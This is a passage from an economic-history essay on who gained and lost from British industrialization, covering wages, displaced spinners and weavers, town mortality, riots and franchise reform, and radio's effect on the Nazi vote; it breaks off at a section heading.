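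Together, these figures imply that output per worker in 1900 was 2.8 times its 1780 level and real wages were 2.5 times theirs, so wages had mostly caught up. But somebody who started work at fifteen in 1790 would have been sixty-five in 1840. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) quotes three economic historians who judge that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the rise in productivity.

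Allen explains both the pause and its end with a model of the whole economy. New machines made labour more productive, but only if employers or others also paid for mills, equipment and workers' housing. Employers could seldom substitute labour for capital, or capital for labour. Capital therefore became scarce, and its annual return rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Profits grew as a share of national income, while wages stagnated.

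The high profits then paid for the investment that ended the shortage. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so all the savings came from landlords and capitalists. Allen estimated how much each group saved:

investment as a share of national income = 0.138 × rent's share + 0.196 × profits' share

Allen estimates that rent and profits each made up about 22% of income in 1770, for which the formula gives an investment rate of 7%. By the 1850s profits had risen to 42% and rent had fallen to 10.5%, which gives a rate of almost 10%. Once capital was growing as fast as the machines required, further productivity gains raised wages too. In terms of the model of repair and feedback, the harm led to its own repair, but this took about half a century.

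Population growth worsened the shortage, because every extra worker needed equipment and a house. When Allen ran the model without the population boom, the pause almost disappeared. But after 1860 the population grew as fast as before and wages still rose, because by then there was enough capital.

The model reproduces the timing of the change well, but this is a weaker test than it looks because Allen set the model up to match the shares of wages, profits and rent in 1770 and 1860. It was therefore almost certain to show a large shift towards profits. If those shares are wrong, the model explains a shift that did not happen.

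### The dispute over who gained

Crafts argues that they are wrong. He first corrects the headline figures, putting the rise in output per worker from 1780 to 1840 at 39% by Allen's own method, and the rise in real wages on Allen's preferred price index at 18%. He then uses newer estimates of national income to recalculate labour's share, with very different results:

| Year | Labour's share, Allen | Labour's share, Crafts | Profits' share, Crafts | Rent's share, both |
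|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 17.2% | 22% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 25.9% | 18% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 28.3% | 12.5% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 31.3% | 8.5% |

According to Crafts's figures, profits grew at the expense of landlords. He calls this a redistribution from the old rich to the new, with no lasting loss to labour's share of income.

The difference comes from how the two economists adjust wages for prices. Suppose a mill hand earns 10 shillings a week for making 20 yards of cloth, which sell for 20 shillings. A better machine doubles the output, but the price of cloth halves, so the week's work still sells for 20 shillings and the wage stays at 10. Labour's share is half in both cases. The wage now buys twice as much cloth but no more bread, so a family that spends most of its money on food is hardly better off. Allen had to calculate labour's share from what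 wages would buy in the shops, whereas Crafts could use the prices of what workers produced, which is the right measure for calculating that share.

Some of the missing gains went to people who bought the cloth, including customers abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports Britain got for a given quantity of exports fell by 44%.

Crafts has the better case on labour's share of income. Allen himself later estimated it at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846, using income tables from the period. But this did little for workers at the time, whose real wages rose only 14% from 1770 to 1830 in the Allen series that Crafts uses. Crafts considers even that a good result, because in earlier centuries such rapid population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter.

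Other researchers have higher estimates of wage growth. In *Unreal wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used payments to workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a labourer worked. Their figures imply that wages rose 35% between 1780 and 1840, while Gregory Clark's series gives 46.5%. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either. A 35% rise over that period is only about half a percent a year, and people with yearly contracts may have been more secure than most workers.

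The dispute affects what the period can teach about later technologies. If Allen is right, a burst of invention inherently shifts income from workers to owners, and the owners' savings eventually correct this. A heavy tax on profits in 1820 might then have delayed the recovery unless the government had invested the money. If Crafts is right, the main trouble was that productivity grew too slowly to raise living standards much, and food prices did more harm than mill owners' profits. Britain would then offer no precedent for a technology that raises output quickly while cutting labour's share. The published version, Crafts (2022), concludes that economists who want one "must look elsewhere". Anyone who expects AI to be such a technology would therefore lack a precedent in which workers recovered.

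### The hand-spinners

Average wages include only people who earn a wage. When a woman lost her spinning work and found no other, she dropped out of the average, which could even rise as a result. This makes women like her, the largest group of losers from early industrialization, easy to overlook.

Around 1770 about 700,000 people in Britain, 8% of the population, spun wool, flax or cotton by hand. Nearly all were women, with some children. They fitted spinning around farm work, and in some months it was the only paid work available. Between 1760 and 1830 machines raised a spinner's output more than a hundredfold. In the 1851 census, less than 1% of the population had the new factory jobs, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. These figures come from Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of research published in 2026.

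Nobody collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider relied on more than 200 written sources. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief surveyed parishes across England and Wales, and 1,563 replied. About 14% had no work for women, 34% had little or irregular work, and 19% had only seasonal work, though this last group partly overlaps with the others. Schneider also traced places that the travel writer Arthur Young described around 1770. Spinning was common in more than 40% of them then, and only one was short of work for women. By 1834 none reported any spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women.

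The farming depression of the 1830s must have caused some of the shortage of work, and parishes asking for help with their poor had a reason to stress how little work there was. But several parishes named the loss of spinning unprompted. The answers also count against the view that women gave up paid work because they preferred to keep house, since the parishes described a lack of jobs.

According to *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier version of the research, the damage from the loss of spinning work began in the 1780s and lasted until at least the mid-1830s, long enough to affect two generations of women. It may also have contributed to a longer decline in women's paid employment, which Schneider notes did not return to its pre-industrial level in Britain until the 1980s. The loss of spinning can explain only part of that gap, because laws,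 trade unions and ideas about family life also kept women out of paid work in the intervening 150 years.

### The handloom weavers

Spinning machines at first helped handloom weavers, because the mills' cheap cotton yarn increased demand for weaving. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of cotton handloom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. A weaver's weekly pay rose from about 6 shillings in 1770 to 23 shillings in 1805. By 1830 it had fallen back to 6 shillings, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left.

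Allen argues that the boom helped to cause the collapse by raising weavers' pay enough to make power looms worth building. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 passed the shuttle across the cloth 35 times a minute on average, while a good weaver managed 65. Allen calculates that at the wages of the time, and with a new machine for preparing the yarn, a power loom needed 33 passes a minute to break even. If weavers' pay had stayed at its pre-boom level relative to building labourers' pay, a power loom would have needed about 70, which loom-makers did not reach until around 1820.

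Evidence from Ireland provides some support for this. The same looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but employers in Ulster kept using hand weavers for longer because the weavers were so poor that they worked for about a shilling a day. Employers switched to power looms in the 1850s, after the Famine had reduced the workforce and wages had risen.

In England, the share of cotton cloth woven on power looms rose from 5% to 95% between about 1815 and 1845. Pay collapsed well before the jobs disappeared, because weavers stayed in the only trade they knew and accepted less for each piece. A count of jobs in 1825 would therefore have missed most of the harm. Kishtainy describes weavers in Manchester working 18-hour days to survive.

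When weavers did leave their trade, they spread some of the harm to other trades. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) reports that handloom weavers made up 10% of the male workforce in 1820, a figure that presumably includes wool and linen weavers. Many moved into other hand trades such as stocking-knitting, which was easy to learn, and drove down pay there too. By the 1840s poverty was widespread among the knitters, although no machine had yet replaced them. Their pay recovered only when steam-powered factories took over knitting as well. This compounding of harm helps explain how average wages could stand still while builders and mill workers were earning more.

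### The bootmakers

English bootmaking went through a similar change with much less suffering, as far as the records show. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather, and factories gradually replaced craftsmen who made whole boots by hand. Vipond (2024), in *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, used census records from 1851 to 1911 to work out which tasks each bootmaker did, and followed individuals from one census to the next. About 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs replaced them. Men already in the trade were rarely displaced, and the number of craftsmen fell because fewer young men took up the craft.

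Cheaper boots sold in larger numbers, which helped create jobs, but the new jobs were in different places. According to Platypus Economics' *What Victorian Bootmakers Can Teach*, almost half of them went to two counties, Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, while nearly everywhere else lost work. A young man in Devon who would once have learned the trade from a neighbour now had to move or find other work.

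Vipond's census records show occupations but not earnings, so they cannot rule out that older bootmakers stayed in the trade for less and less money, as handloom weavers were doing in 1825.

American evidence gives some reason to suspect this. Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, studied a machine that stitched soles sixty times faster than a shoemaker could. Its owner licensed it in only a few counties, and by 1870 there were about 700 machines in 15 of them. How much competition shoemakers elsewhere faced depended on how cheaply railways could bring in factory shoes. Cockriel compared these shoemakers with people in other occupations in the same counties to remove the effects of other local changes.

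Within ten years, shoemakers in the most exposed tenth of counties were 23 percentage points more likely to have left the trade than those in the least exposed tenth. Among shoemakers with enough property to be recorded, those in the most exposed counties owned 16% less, a difference of more than a year's pay. The children of exposed shoemakers got less schooling and still had worse-paid jobs in 1900. Cockriel estimates that shoemakers and their children lost $66 million in total, about as much as the machine saved in production costs. But people from poorer and less literate families took the new factory jobs and gained from them.

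| Trade | Workers | Pace of change | Other work | How the trade shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-spinning, Britain | 700,000 around 1770 | Gone by the 1830s | Little for women in many parishes | Work ran out |
| Cotton handloom weaving, Britain | 240,000 in 1820 | Power looms took over in 30 years | Other hand trades, with falling pay | Pay collapsed, then jobs went |
| Bootmaking, England | 220,000 in 1851 | Gradual, over 60 years | New factory jobs, half of them in two counties | Fewer young men entered |
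| Shoemaking, United States | 130,000 in 1860 | Large effects within 10 years | Lower-paid factory and unskilled work | Shoemakers left, and fewer of their children entered |

How fast each trade shrank helps to explain the different outcomes. If people work for forty years, about 2.5% of a trade retires each year, so it can shrink at that rate without anyone having to leave early. English bootmaking lost 152,000 craft jobs over sixty years, or a little over 1% of its workforce a year. Handloom weaving shrank mostly in the 1830s and 1840s, by roughly 4% of its peak workforce a year, which was too fast for retirement alone to account for.

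Hand-spinning does not fit this pattern. It took up to sixty years to disappear, or under 2% a year, yet women were still short of work at the end because spinners' daughters had no growing trade to enter instead. A slow decline protects people already in a trade, but the next generation also needs other work.

### Death and growth in the towns

The shortage of capital that held back wages in Allen's account also affected housing. Builders put up back-to-back houses with thin walls and no ventilation, within walking distance of the mills. Towns had too little clean water and few sewers, so cholera and typhoid spread easily.

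At the death rates of 1841, a baby born in rural Surrey could expect to live about 45 years, and one born in Liverpool about 26. This gap between town and country is well established because the government registered deaths across England and Wales from 1837. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy in Britain's largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and did not clearly pass its earlier level until the 1870s. Their figure for the 1820s rests on very few records, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

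Life expectancy can be roughly converted into deaths, because in a population of steady size the yearly death rate is one divided by life expectancy. A city of 300,000 people with a life expectancy of 29 would have about 1,800 more deaths a year than if life expectancy had stayed at 35, and about 3,700 more than if its people had lived as long as those in Surrey. The smaller number is a better measure of the decline in health in the 1830s, while the larger one is closer to the added risk a family took by moving from a healthy village to find work.

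The evidence from heights is less certain. Adult height depends partly on food and illness in childhood, and army records suggest that British men born around 1850 were shorter than those born in the 1820s. This is consistent with worse childhood conditions in the towns but doesn't prove them, because the recruits were volunteers. When civilian jobs paid better, taller and healthier men had less reason to enlist, so the average recruit could get shorter even if the population did not.

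The excess deaths eventually ended. Public health laws in the 1870s began to improve conditions, and towns spent heavily on water and sewers after reforms gave more of their residents a vote. By the 1890s, life expectancy in the large cities had reached 42 by Szreter and Mooney's estimate, only about four years below the national average, though this came two generations too late for the children of the 1830s. Rising wages helped people eat better, but a family could not buy its own sewer, so the improvement in health depended on governments in a way that the recovery of wages did not.

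### What coal left behind

Coal smoke lasted longer than the slums. London's smog of 1952 killed about 4,000 people, and Parliament passed Clean Air Acts in 1956 and 1968. By the 1970s industrial coal smoke had largely gone from English cities. The dark form of the peppered moth had become dominant in the nineteenth century, when soot blackened the trees the moths rested on, but the pale form returned quickly after 1970.

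The divide between rich and poor neighbourhoods has lasted longer. In many former industrial cities the east side is poorer, and Heblich, Trew and Zylberberg (2021), in *East-Side Story*, attribute part of this to smoke carried by the wind, which in England blows mostly from the west. They found more than 5,000 factory chimneys on maps of 70 English urban areas from 1880 to 1900, and used an atmospheric model to estimate where the smoke went. In 1881, the predicted share of low-skilled workers was 16 percentage points higher in one of Manchester's dirtier neighbourhoods than in one of its cleaner ones. The gap was similar in 2011, when house prices also differed by 40%.

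Factory owners might have built upwind of areas that were already poor. Heblich and colleagues therefore used the waterways of 1827 as an instrument for factory location, since steam engines needed water for cooling. They compared upwind and downwind neighbourhoods at the same distance from the water and got similar results. The neighbourhoods later downwind of the chimneys were also no poorer than others in 1817, before factories burned much coal. This evidence is stronger than that in most studies of such long periods, because few other causes of poverty would follow the direction of the wind.

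The smoke drove away people who could afford to leave. Once an area was poor, better-off families avoided it because of who lived there, even after the air had cleared. Neighbourhoods that had been moderately polluted moved back towards the average between 1971 and 2011, but those that had been the most and least polluted hardly changed. That resembles the threshold in the simple model. Policy also contributed. Heblich and colleagues estimate that segregation would have fallen markedly if the amount and location of social housing had stayed as they were in 1971.

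This is certainly a lasting effect, but how much lasting damage it has done is less clear. The study explains where poor people live within a city, but does not show that smoke made more people poor. If the wind had blown the other way, the west side might be the poor one today. The harm lies in segregation itself, for example if growing up among poor neighbours makes children do worse, and the study does not measure that.

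*In the Shadow of Coal* (2018), by Martin Obschonka and colleagues, used personality tests from more than 380,000 people in England and Wales. People today were on average more anxious and less conscientious, and had a lower life expectancy, in places where large coal-based industries had employed more of the workforce in the early nineteenth century. The results were similar when the researchers used the location of coalfields as an instrument, except for life satisfaction.

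Coalfields are a poor instrument for isolating the harms of early industry. The same districts lost their mines and heavy industry in the twentieth century, which could have made people anxious and ill even if early industry had left no lasting damage. Many of their more ambitious residents had also moved away. Obschonka and colleagues found signs that migration and continuing hardship explain part of the pattern. Their results suggest that depending on coal was bad for these places over two centuries, but cannot separate the damage done when the industry arrived from the damage done when it left.

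## Industrialization, 1811 to 1918: riots, repression and reform

Few of the people who lost their work or health to industrialization had any say in government. In 1830 at most 3% of the English population could vote, and workers who rioted faced soldiers and hanging. Yet by 1918 Britain had given the vote to all men and many women, and had long limited working hours in its factories. Germany and Russia industrialized later, and both had revolutions before the First World War ended.

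### The Luddites

In 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-operated machines called frames, began breaking into workshops at night and smashing the frames. They claimed to follow Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, had wrecked two frames in 1779. Knitters had used frames for two centuries and did not want to abolish them. They targeted employers who cut pay, hired people without an apprenticeship, or sold shoddy stockings made from cut-up cloth. The croppers of Yorkshire, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, went further and set out to destroy the machines that did their job.

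The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men. The movement soon collapsed, apart from scattered attacks over the next few years. The croppers lost their trade anyway, and by 1817 more than a third of the roughly 3,400 in Yorkshire had no work.

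According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, while textiles employed up to a million people, and far more people stood to gain from cheap cloth than to lose by it. The small numbers must have made the rising easier to contain. The gains from cheap cloth are a weaker explanation, because average real wages had hardly begun to rise by 1812 and bread was very expensive that year. Most people who sympathized with the Luddites could not vote.

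### The Swing riots

The next large rising came from farm labourers. Threshing, the work of beating grain out of its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain, and a water-powered one about ten times as much.

In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials, across 45 counties. Farmers received threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". The army put the riots down and the courts passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

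Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how far the machines caused the riots. They located the machines by searching nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements, which typically described a farm for sale or listed a manufacturer's customers. They then added machines from Board of Agriculture surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

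Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had on average 0.037 fewer recorded machines and 0.206 fewer riots than parishes with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 5.6 riots per machine. Adjusting for other differences between parishes raises the estimate to about 6.5.

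That figure is almost certainly too high. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. If the records missed nearly nine machines in ten everywhere, the true difference in machines was about nine times the recorded one, and each machine led to fewer than one riot on average.

The evidence that machines caused riots holds after this correction, but it still assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. Wheat farms needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, so their labourers might have been restless even without machines. In *Rage Against the Machines*, the working-paper version of the study, Voth and Caprettini (2017) calculate that their result would remain statistically significant unless such a direct effect explained about three-quarters of the link between soil and riots. Parishes with light soil had also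 been no more violent than others before 1830, although violence was too rare everywhere for this to be a strong test.

In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire, since somebody will always throw a match but "the forest has to be dry". An extra machine was associated with three times as many additional riots in parishes far from a manufacturing town as in parishes nearer to one, where labourers could leave for other work. The link between machines and riots was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had kept cows and sheep. These comparisons are only suggestive because they do not use the soil instrument, but they fit the experience of the hand-spinners.

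The Swing rioters may have achieved more than the Luddites. Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage during the riots. Voth and Caprettini estimate that parishes at an average distance from the machine-breaking (32 km) had a third more inventors over the following ten years than parishes where it took place, and that their farmers adopted 42% more labour-saving machinery between 1832 and 1853. In their working paper, they describe this as a slowdown lasting decades in the riot areas, though the evidence on inventors covers only one decade. They left these results out of the published article, and the places near the riots may have differed from the rest in other ways. If the effect was real, the riots kept some labourers in winter work for years longer but slowed progress in farming.

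### The Reform Act of 1832

The riots may also have helped to change who could vote. Before 1832 Dunwich, a Suffolk port that had mostly fallen into the sea, sent two members to Parliament, while Manchester sent none. In November 1830, at the height of the riots, the Tory government fell. The Whigs, who favoured limited reform, took office under Earl Grey. Their reform bill survived its first major vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Grey then called an election and won a solid majority, but it took another year and more riots in the towns to get the bill through the House of Lords.

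Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, compared the results of the 1831 election in 244 English constituencies. For each riot within 10 km, reformers won an extra 0.47% of the seats. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies an effect of about 4.5 percentage points, or a third of the reformers' 13.7-point gain since the previous year, though Aidt and Franck put the share at about half. Riots more than 50 km away made no clear difference. Places that later had riots did not favour reformers in the 1830 election, which took place before most of the violence.

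Aidt and Franck also used the walking time to each constituency from Sevenoaks in Kent as an instrument, because the rioting had spread from there along the roads. This gave a much larger estimate of the effect. But the instrument has the same weakness as distance from Mainz in the studies of printing, so the smaller estimate is safer.

In a later study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck examined how 466 English members of Parliament voted when the bill passed by one vote. Rural riots had no clear influence on them. Violence in the towns had some, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. Self-interest also played a part. The bill raised the number of county seats from 80 to 144, and members who already held one were 27 percentage points more likely to support it.

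These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. A voter in a market town might see haystacks burning, while most members of Parliament had a house in London and many did not live in the places they represented. The majority was only one, so any of these influences could have decided the vote.

The Reform Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. It gave the vote to better-off householders and tenant farmers, but not to the labourers who had rioted. Two years later the new Parliament made poor relief harsher, aiming to force people who needed help into workhouses.

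### Why a ruling class would share power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that landowners let other people vote to avoid a revolution, even though they could call on the army. Landowners could have offered the poor money instead, but the poor would have expected the payments to stop as soon as the danger passed. The vote is harder to take back, so it makes a promise of future help believable.

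To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the rich can transfer at most £1 a year to each worker, and that workers value a pound next year at 95p today. If workers have the vote, they can insist on the full transfer every year, which is worth £20 to each of them. Without the vote, they receive it only in years when they can threaten a revolution. If they can threaten one now, the transfers are worth £2.90 if the threat returns on average one year in ten, and £16.20 if it returns four years in five. Workers who could each gain £10 from a revolution would therefore accept transfers without the vote if they were organized well enough to threaten one in most years. If they could do so only once a decade, they would revolt unless they got the vote.

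The theory therefore predicts that strong labour movements may get welfare while weaker ones get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Otto von Bismarck's government introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889 without giving parliament control of the state. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited this work in explaining why Acemoglu and Robinson won a share of that year's economics prize.

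In Britain, Grey said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution", but Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misinterpret Grey's statements. The Whig leaders had also wanted to give more property owners the vote long before the riots.

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, question whether fear of revolution alone explains why elites extended the vote. They suggest that part of the elite gained from a larger electorate because politicians then had to win support with public services instead of relying on favours to a few. This would help explain why towns spent more on sewers once more residents could vote.

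### The Chartists and the Factory Acts

The Chartists are a harder case for the theory. They took their name from the People's Charter of 1838, which demanded a vote for every man, a secret ballot, equal constituencies, annual elections, pay for members of Parliament and an end to the property requirement for members. Their petition of 1842 had more than three million signatures, in a country of fewer than nineteen million people. Parliament rejected it, as it did their petitions of 1839 and 1848. At Newport in 1839, soldiers fired on a Chartist crowd and killed about twenty people.

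Parliament did not extend the vote again until 1867. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that reform bills failed in the quiet 1850s, and that the Act of 1867 followed an economic slump and riots in London's Hyde Park. Yet the Chartists had applied far more pressure than the Hyde Park crowd and did not get the vote. Their model leaves out the option of using force and waiting for unrest to pass, which is roughly what Britain did with the Luddites, the Swing rioters and the Chartists. This approach worked partly because the army stayed loyal. Engels' pause was also ending by the 1840s, and Chartism lost support as wages rose and food became cheaper.

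Parliament acted earlier on child labour, but still slowly. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771, and children were soon working twelve hours a day or more in mills like it. Laws of 1802 and 1819 set limits that hardly anyone enforced. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day, and provided four inspectors for the whole country. The inspectors' reports gave reformers evidence for stricter laws, including a ten-hour limit for women and teenagers in 1847. Reform could therefore be self-reinforcing, as harm can be, because each law helped reformers see what the next one should do.

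| Harm or demand | Starting point | Remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young children working in cotton mills | First water-powered mill, 1771 | Age limit with inspectors, 1833 | 62 years |
| Secret ballot | People's Charter, 1838 | Ballot Act, 1872 | 34 years |
| Vote for every man | People's Charter, 1838 | Reform of 1918 | 80 years |
| Farm labourers without the vote | Swing riots, 1830 | Reform of 1884 | 54 years |
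| Farm labourers without winter work | Swing riots, 1830 | Unemployment insurance for farm workers, 1936 | 106 years |

Most of these remedies came too late for the people who first needed them, but they lasted, and later reforms built on them. About 40% of ten-year-olds were enrolled in school in 1870, and nearly all were by 1900. Industrialization had helped change British politics permanently, in a way that most people today would count as a gain.

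### Did industry lead to empire and total war?

Harari's thesis implies a much darker legacy of empire and totalitarian rule. Industry made conquest easier. European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and nearly all of it by 1914. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army under British command killed some 10,000 men, many of them by machine-gun and artillery fire, and lost fewer than fifty of its own.

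Industrial countries did not need colonies. Sweden and Switzerland industrialized without an overseas empire, and Germany was already a major industrial power when it acquired its first colonies in 1884. Governments chose to build empires for reasons that included prestige and rivalry, and industry let them seize more.

The link between industry and the First World War is closer. Railways carried about three million German soldiers in August 1914, then helped keep the armies supplied through four winters. Factories made the shells that caused most battle deaths. Around nine or ten million soldiers died in a little over four years. The war could not have taken this form without industry, because no earlier economy could have kept so many men fighting for so long.

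Mass death in war did not require industrialization. The Taiping rebellion killed at least 20 million people in China between 1850 and 1864, when the country had almost no modern industry. The Thirty Years' War killed a far larger share of the German population than the First World War did.

Industry did not make war inevitable either. Europe's great powers did not fight one another between 1871 and 1914, although their industries were growing fast. The crisis of 1914 began with a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, neither a leading industrial country, and spread through alliances and the decisions of a few rulers, ministers and generals. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders deliberately risked a major war, partly to strengthen their position against the socialists at home. Other historians give more weight to fear of Russia's growing army or to mistakes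 on all sides. Railways did make the crisis harder to stop, because they sped up mobilization, and a country that mobilized late risked defeat before its army was ready.

By 1914 British wages had been rising for about seventy years, and German workers were much better off than their grandparents. The First World War, the deadliest event with a strong link to industrialization, therefore came after many of the benefits had reached the leading industrial countries. A society can get through the hardship of the transition to a technology and still suffer a catastrophe from what the technology later allows governments to do.

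### Britain, Germany and Russia

| | Britain | Germany | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in farming, around 1910 | About a tenth | About a third | About three-quarters |
| Political rights in 1914 | About 60% of men could vote, and governments needed a majority in parliament | All men over 25 could vote, but parliament did not choose the government | A weak parliament, with voting rules that favoured landowners |
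| Social insurance and pensions | From 1908 | From 1883 | Limited insurance from 1912 |
| Outcome by the end of 1918 | Vote for all men and many women | Fall of the monarchy | Fall of the monarchy, then a Bolshevik dictatorship and civil war |

The hardship of industrialization does not seem to have been enough to cause a revolution, since Britain did not have one in the 1840s. Karl Marx expected workers to overthrow capitalism first in the most advanced countries, but it happened first in Russia, which had only about three million factory workers and miners in a population of some 170 million. Most Russians were peasants, and many wanted the landlords' land more than better conditions in factories.

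Those three million workers still mattered, because huge plants in the capital, Petrograd, brought many of them together. Strikes there and protests over bread began the revolution of February 1917. A similar wave of strikes had failed to bring down the tsar in 1905, when most of the army remained loyal. By 1917, the war had left the government unable to stop the strikers. After two and a half years of enormous losses, the soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds, and the tsar abdicated within about a week.

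Germany is the best evidence that welfare could not replace political reform indefinitely. Its workers had insurance, large unions and a socialist party that won about a third of the vote in 1912, but they could not vote the government out. This system lasted until Germany's defeat in 1918, when sailors mutinied and the emperor abdicated. Acemoglu and Robinson see the democracy that followed as a concession to the threat of revolution. They say the same of Sweden, even though it had stayed out of the war. Conservatives there accepted full democracy in late 1918, amid protests at home and revolutions abroad.

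Britain also had major strikes before and during the war, and a rebellion in Ireland. But it was on the winning side, and its workers had legal unions, a growing Labour Party and some reason to expect further reform. Earlier concessions probably helped keep it stable, though three countries are too few to separate the effect of concessions from that of victory.

In Russia the damage grew after the Bolsheviks seized power in October 1917. The civil war that followed killed between seven and ten million people, mostly through hunger and disease, and the Bolshevik dictatorship lasted until 1991. Germany's new republic gave women the vote and introduced an eight-hour working day, but the Nazis destroyed the republic after only fourteen years.

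## Radio and television in the twentieth century

Germany's first regular radio service began in October 1923, when the republic was nearly five years old. Ten years later, Hitler was dictator and the country had almost 5 million radio subscribers. Election results suggest that radio reduced the Nazi vote while the party's opponents controlled broadcasting, and began to increase it only after Hitler became chancellor. This is evidence against the claim, made by the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels in August 1933, that the party could not have taken power without radio.

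### Who controlled German radio

The post office and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies in 1923 and 1924, which mostly offered music, plays, lectures and weather reports. Ministers were nervous about what politicians might do with the new medium. The state took a majority stake in the agency that produced political news, and in 1926 a regulation banned all political content.

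The ban lasted until 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties organized a referendum against paying reparations for the First World War. The government campaigned against these parties on the radio, and news and speeches in support of the republic soon became a regular part of the schedule. Before the 1930 election, all the major parties got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. Nazi speakers appeared three times in the summer of 1932, while Chancellor Franz von Papen was seeking their support, and not at all before the election that November.

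In the second half of 1932, Papen's government also put the regional radio companies under the interior ministry and made them all carry a daily "Government Hour". Hitler therefore took over a centralized system when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, counted four radio appearances by Nazi politicians in the ten years before that date and 28 in the five weeks after it. Hitler, who had never spoken on the radio before, made 16 of the 28. The only other party on the air in those five weeks was the Nazis' coalition partner.

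### How radio changed the Nazi vote

These abrupt changes in what listeners heard made a natural experiment possible. Adena and colleagues used the position and power of each transmitter to estimate signal strength in more than 900 districts, then compared the districts' votes in five parliamentary elections from 1928 to 1933. Much of Germany is flat, so signal strength depended heavily on distance from the transmitters, which stood in or near big cities. The researchers therefore had to adjust for each district's population, occupations, religion, earlier votes and distance from the nearest city.

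For every extra 10% of households likely to subscribe to radio, the Nazis gained about 2.2 percentage points less in 1930 than they otherwise would have, and about 1.3 points more in March 1933. Multiplying these effects by the average level of subscription gives an estimate of how the party would have done without radio:

| Election | Political content on the radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
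|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Pro-government, with no Nazi speakers | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Five weeks of Nazi campaigning | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The last column is an extrapolation, because even the worst-served district had some subscribers. But the evidence that radio's effect changed direction is convincing. A better signal was not associated with the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. It then reduced the party's vote in 1930 and increased it in 1933, even when Adena and colleagues used the same signal map for both years. Some hidden difference between the districts could explain this only if its effect on the vote had also reversed when Hitler took over the stations.

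Weimar radio seems to have been more persuasive than the first Nazi broadcasts. Assuming four voters for each subscription, Adena and colleagues estimate that radio changed the behaviour of 37% of the audience it could have influenced in 1930, compared with 10% in March 1933. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mostly at poor workers, few of whom had a radio. It is also easier to put people off a party than to make them vote for it.

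The 2.9 points that radio added in March 1933 were probably not decisive. The Nazis and their coalition partner won just under 52% of the vote, so they might have missed a majority without radio. But they had already suspended most civil liberties and arrested the Communist leaders before the election. The Enabling Act, which let Hitler make laws without parliament, passed later that month by 444 votes to 94.

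Hitler also owed his appointment to a deal among politicians around President Hindenburg, made after the Nazis had lost votes in November 1932. Radio may still have helped him consolidate power. Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of new party members between February and May 1933 to the broadcasts, although radio's effect is hard to separate from the rush to join the winning side.

### Propaganda under the dictatorship

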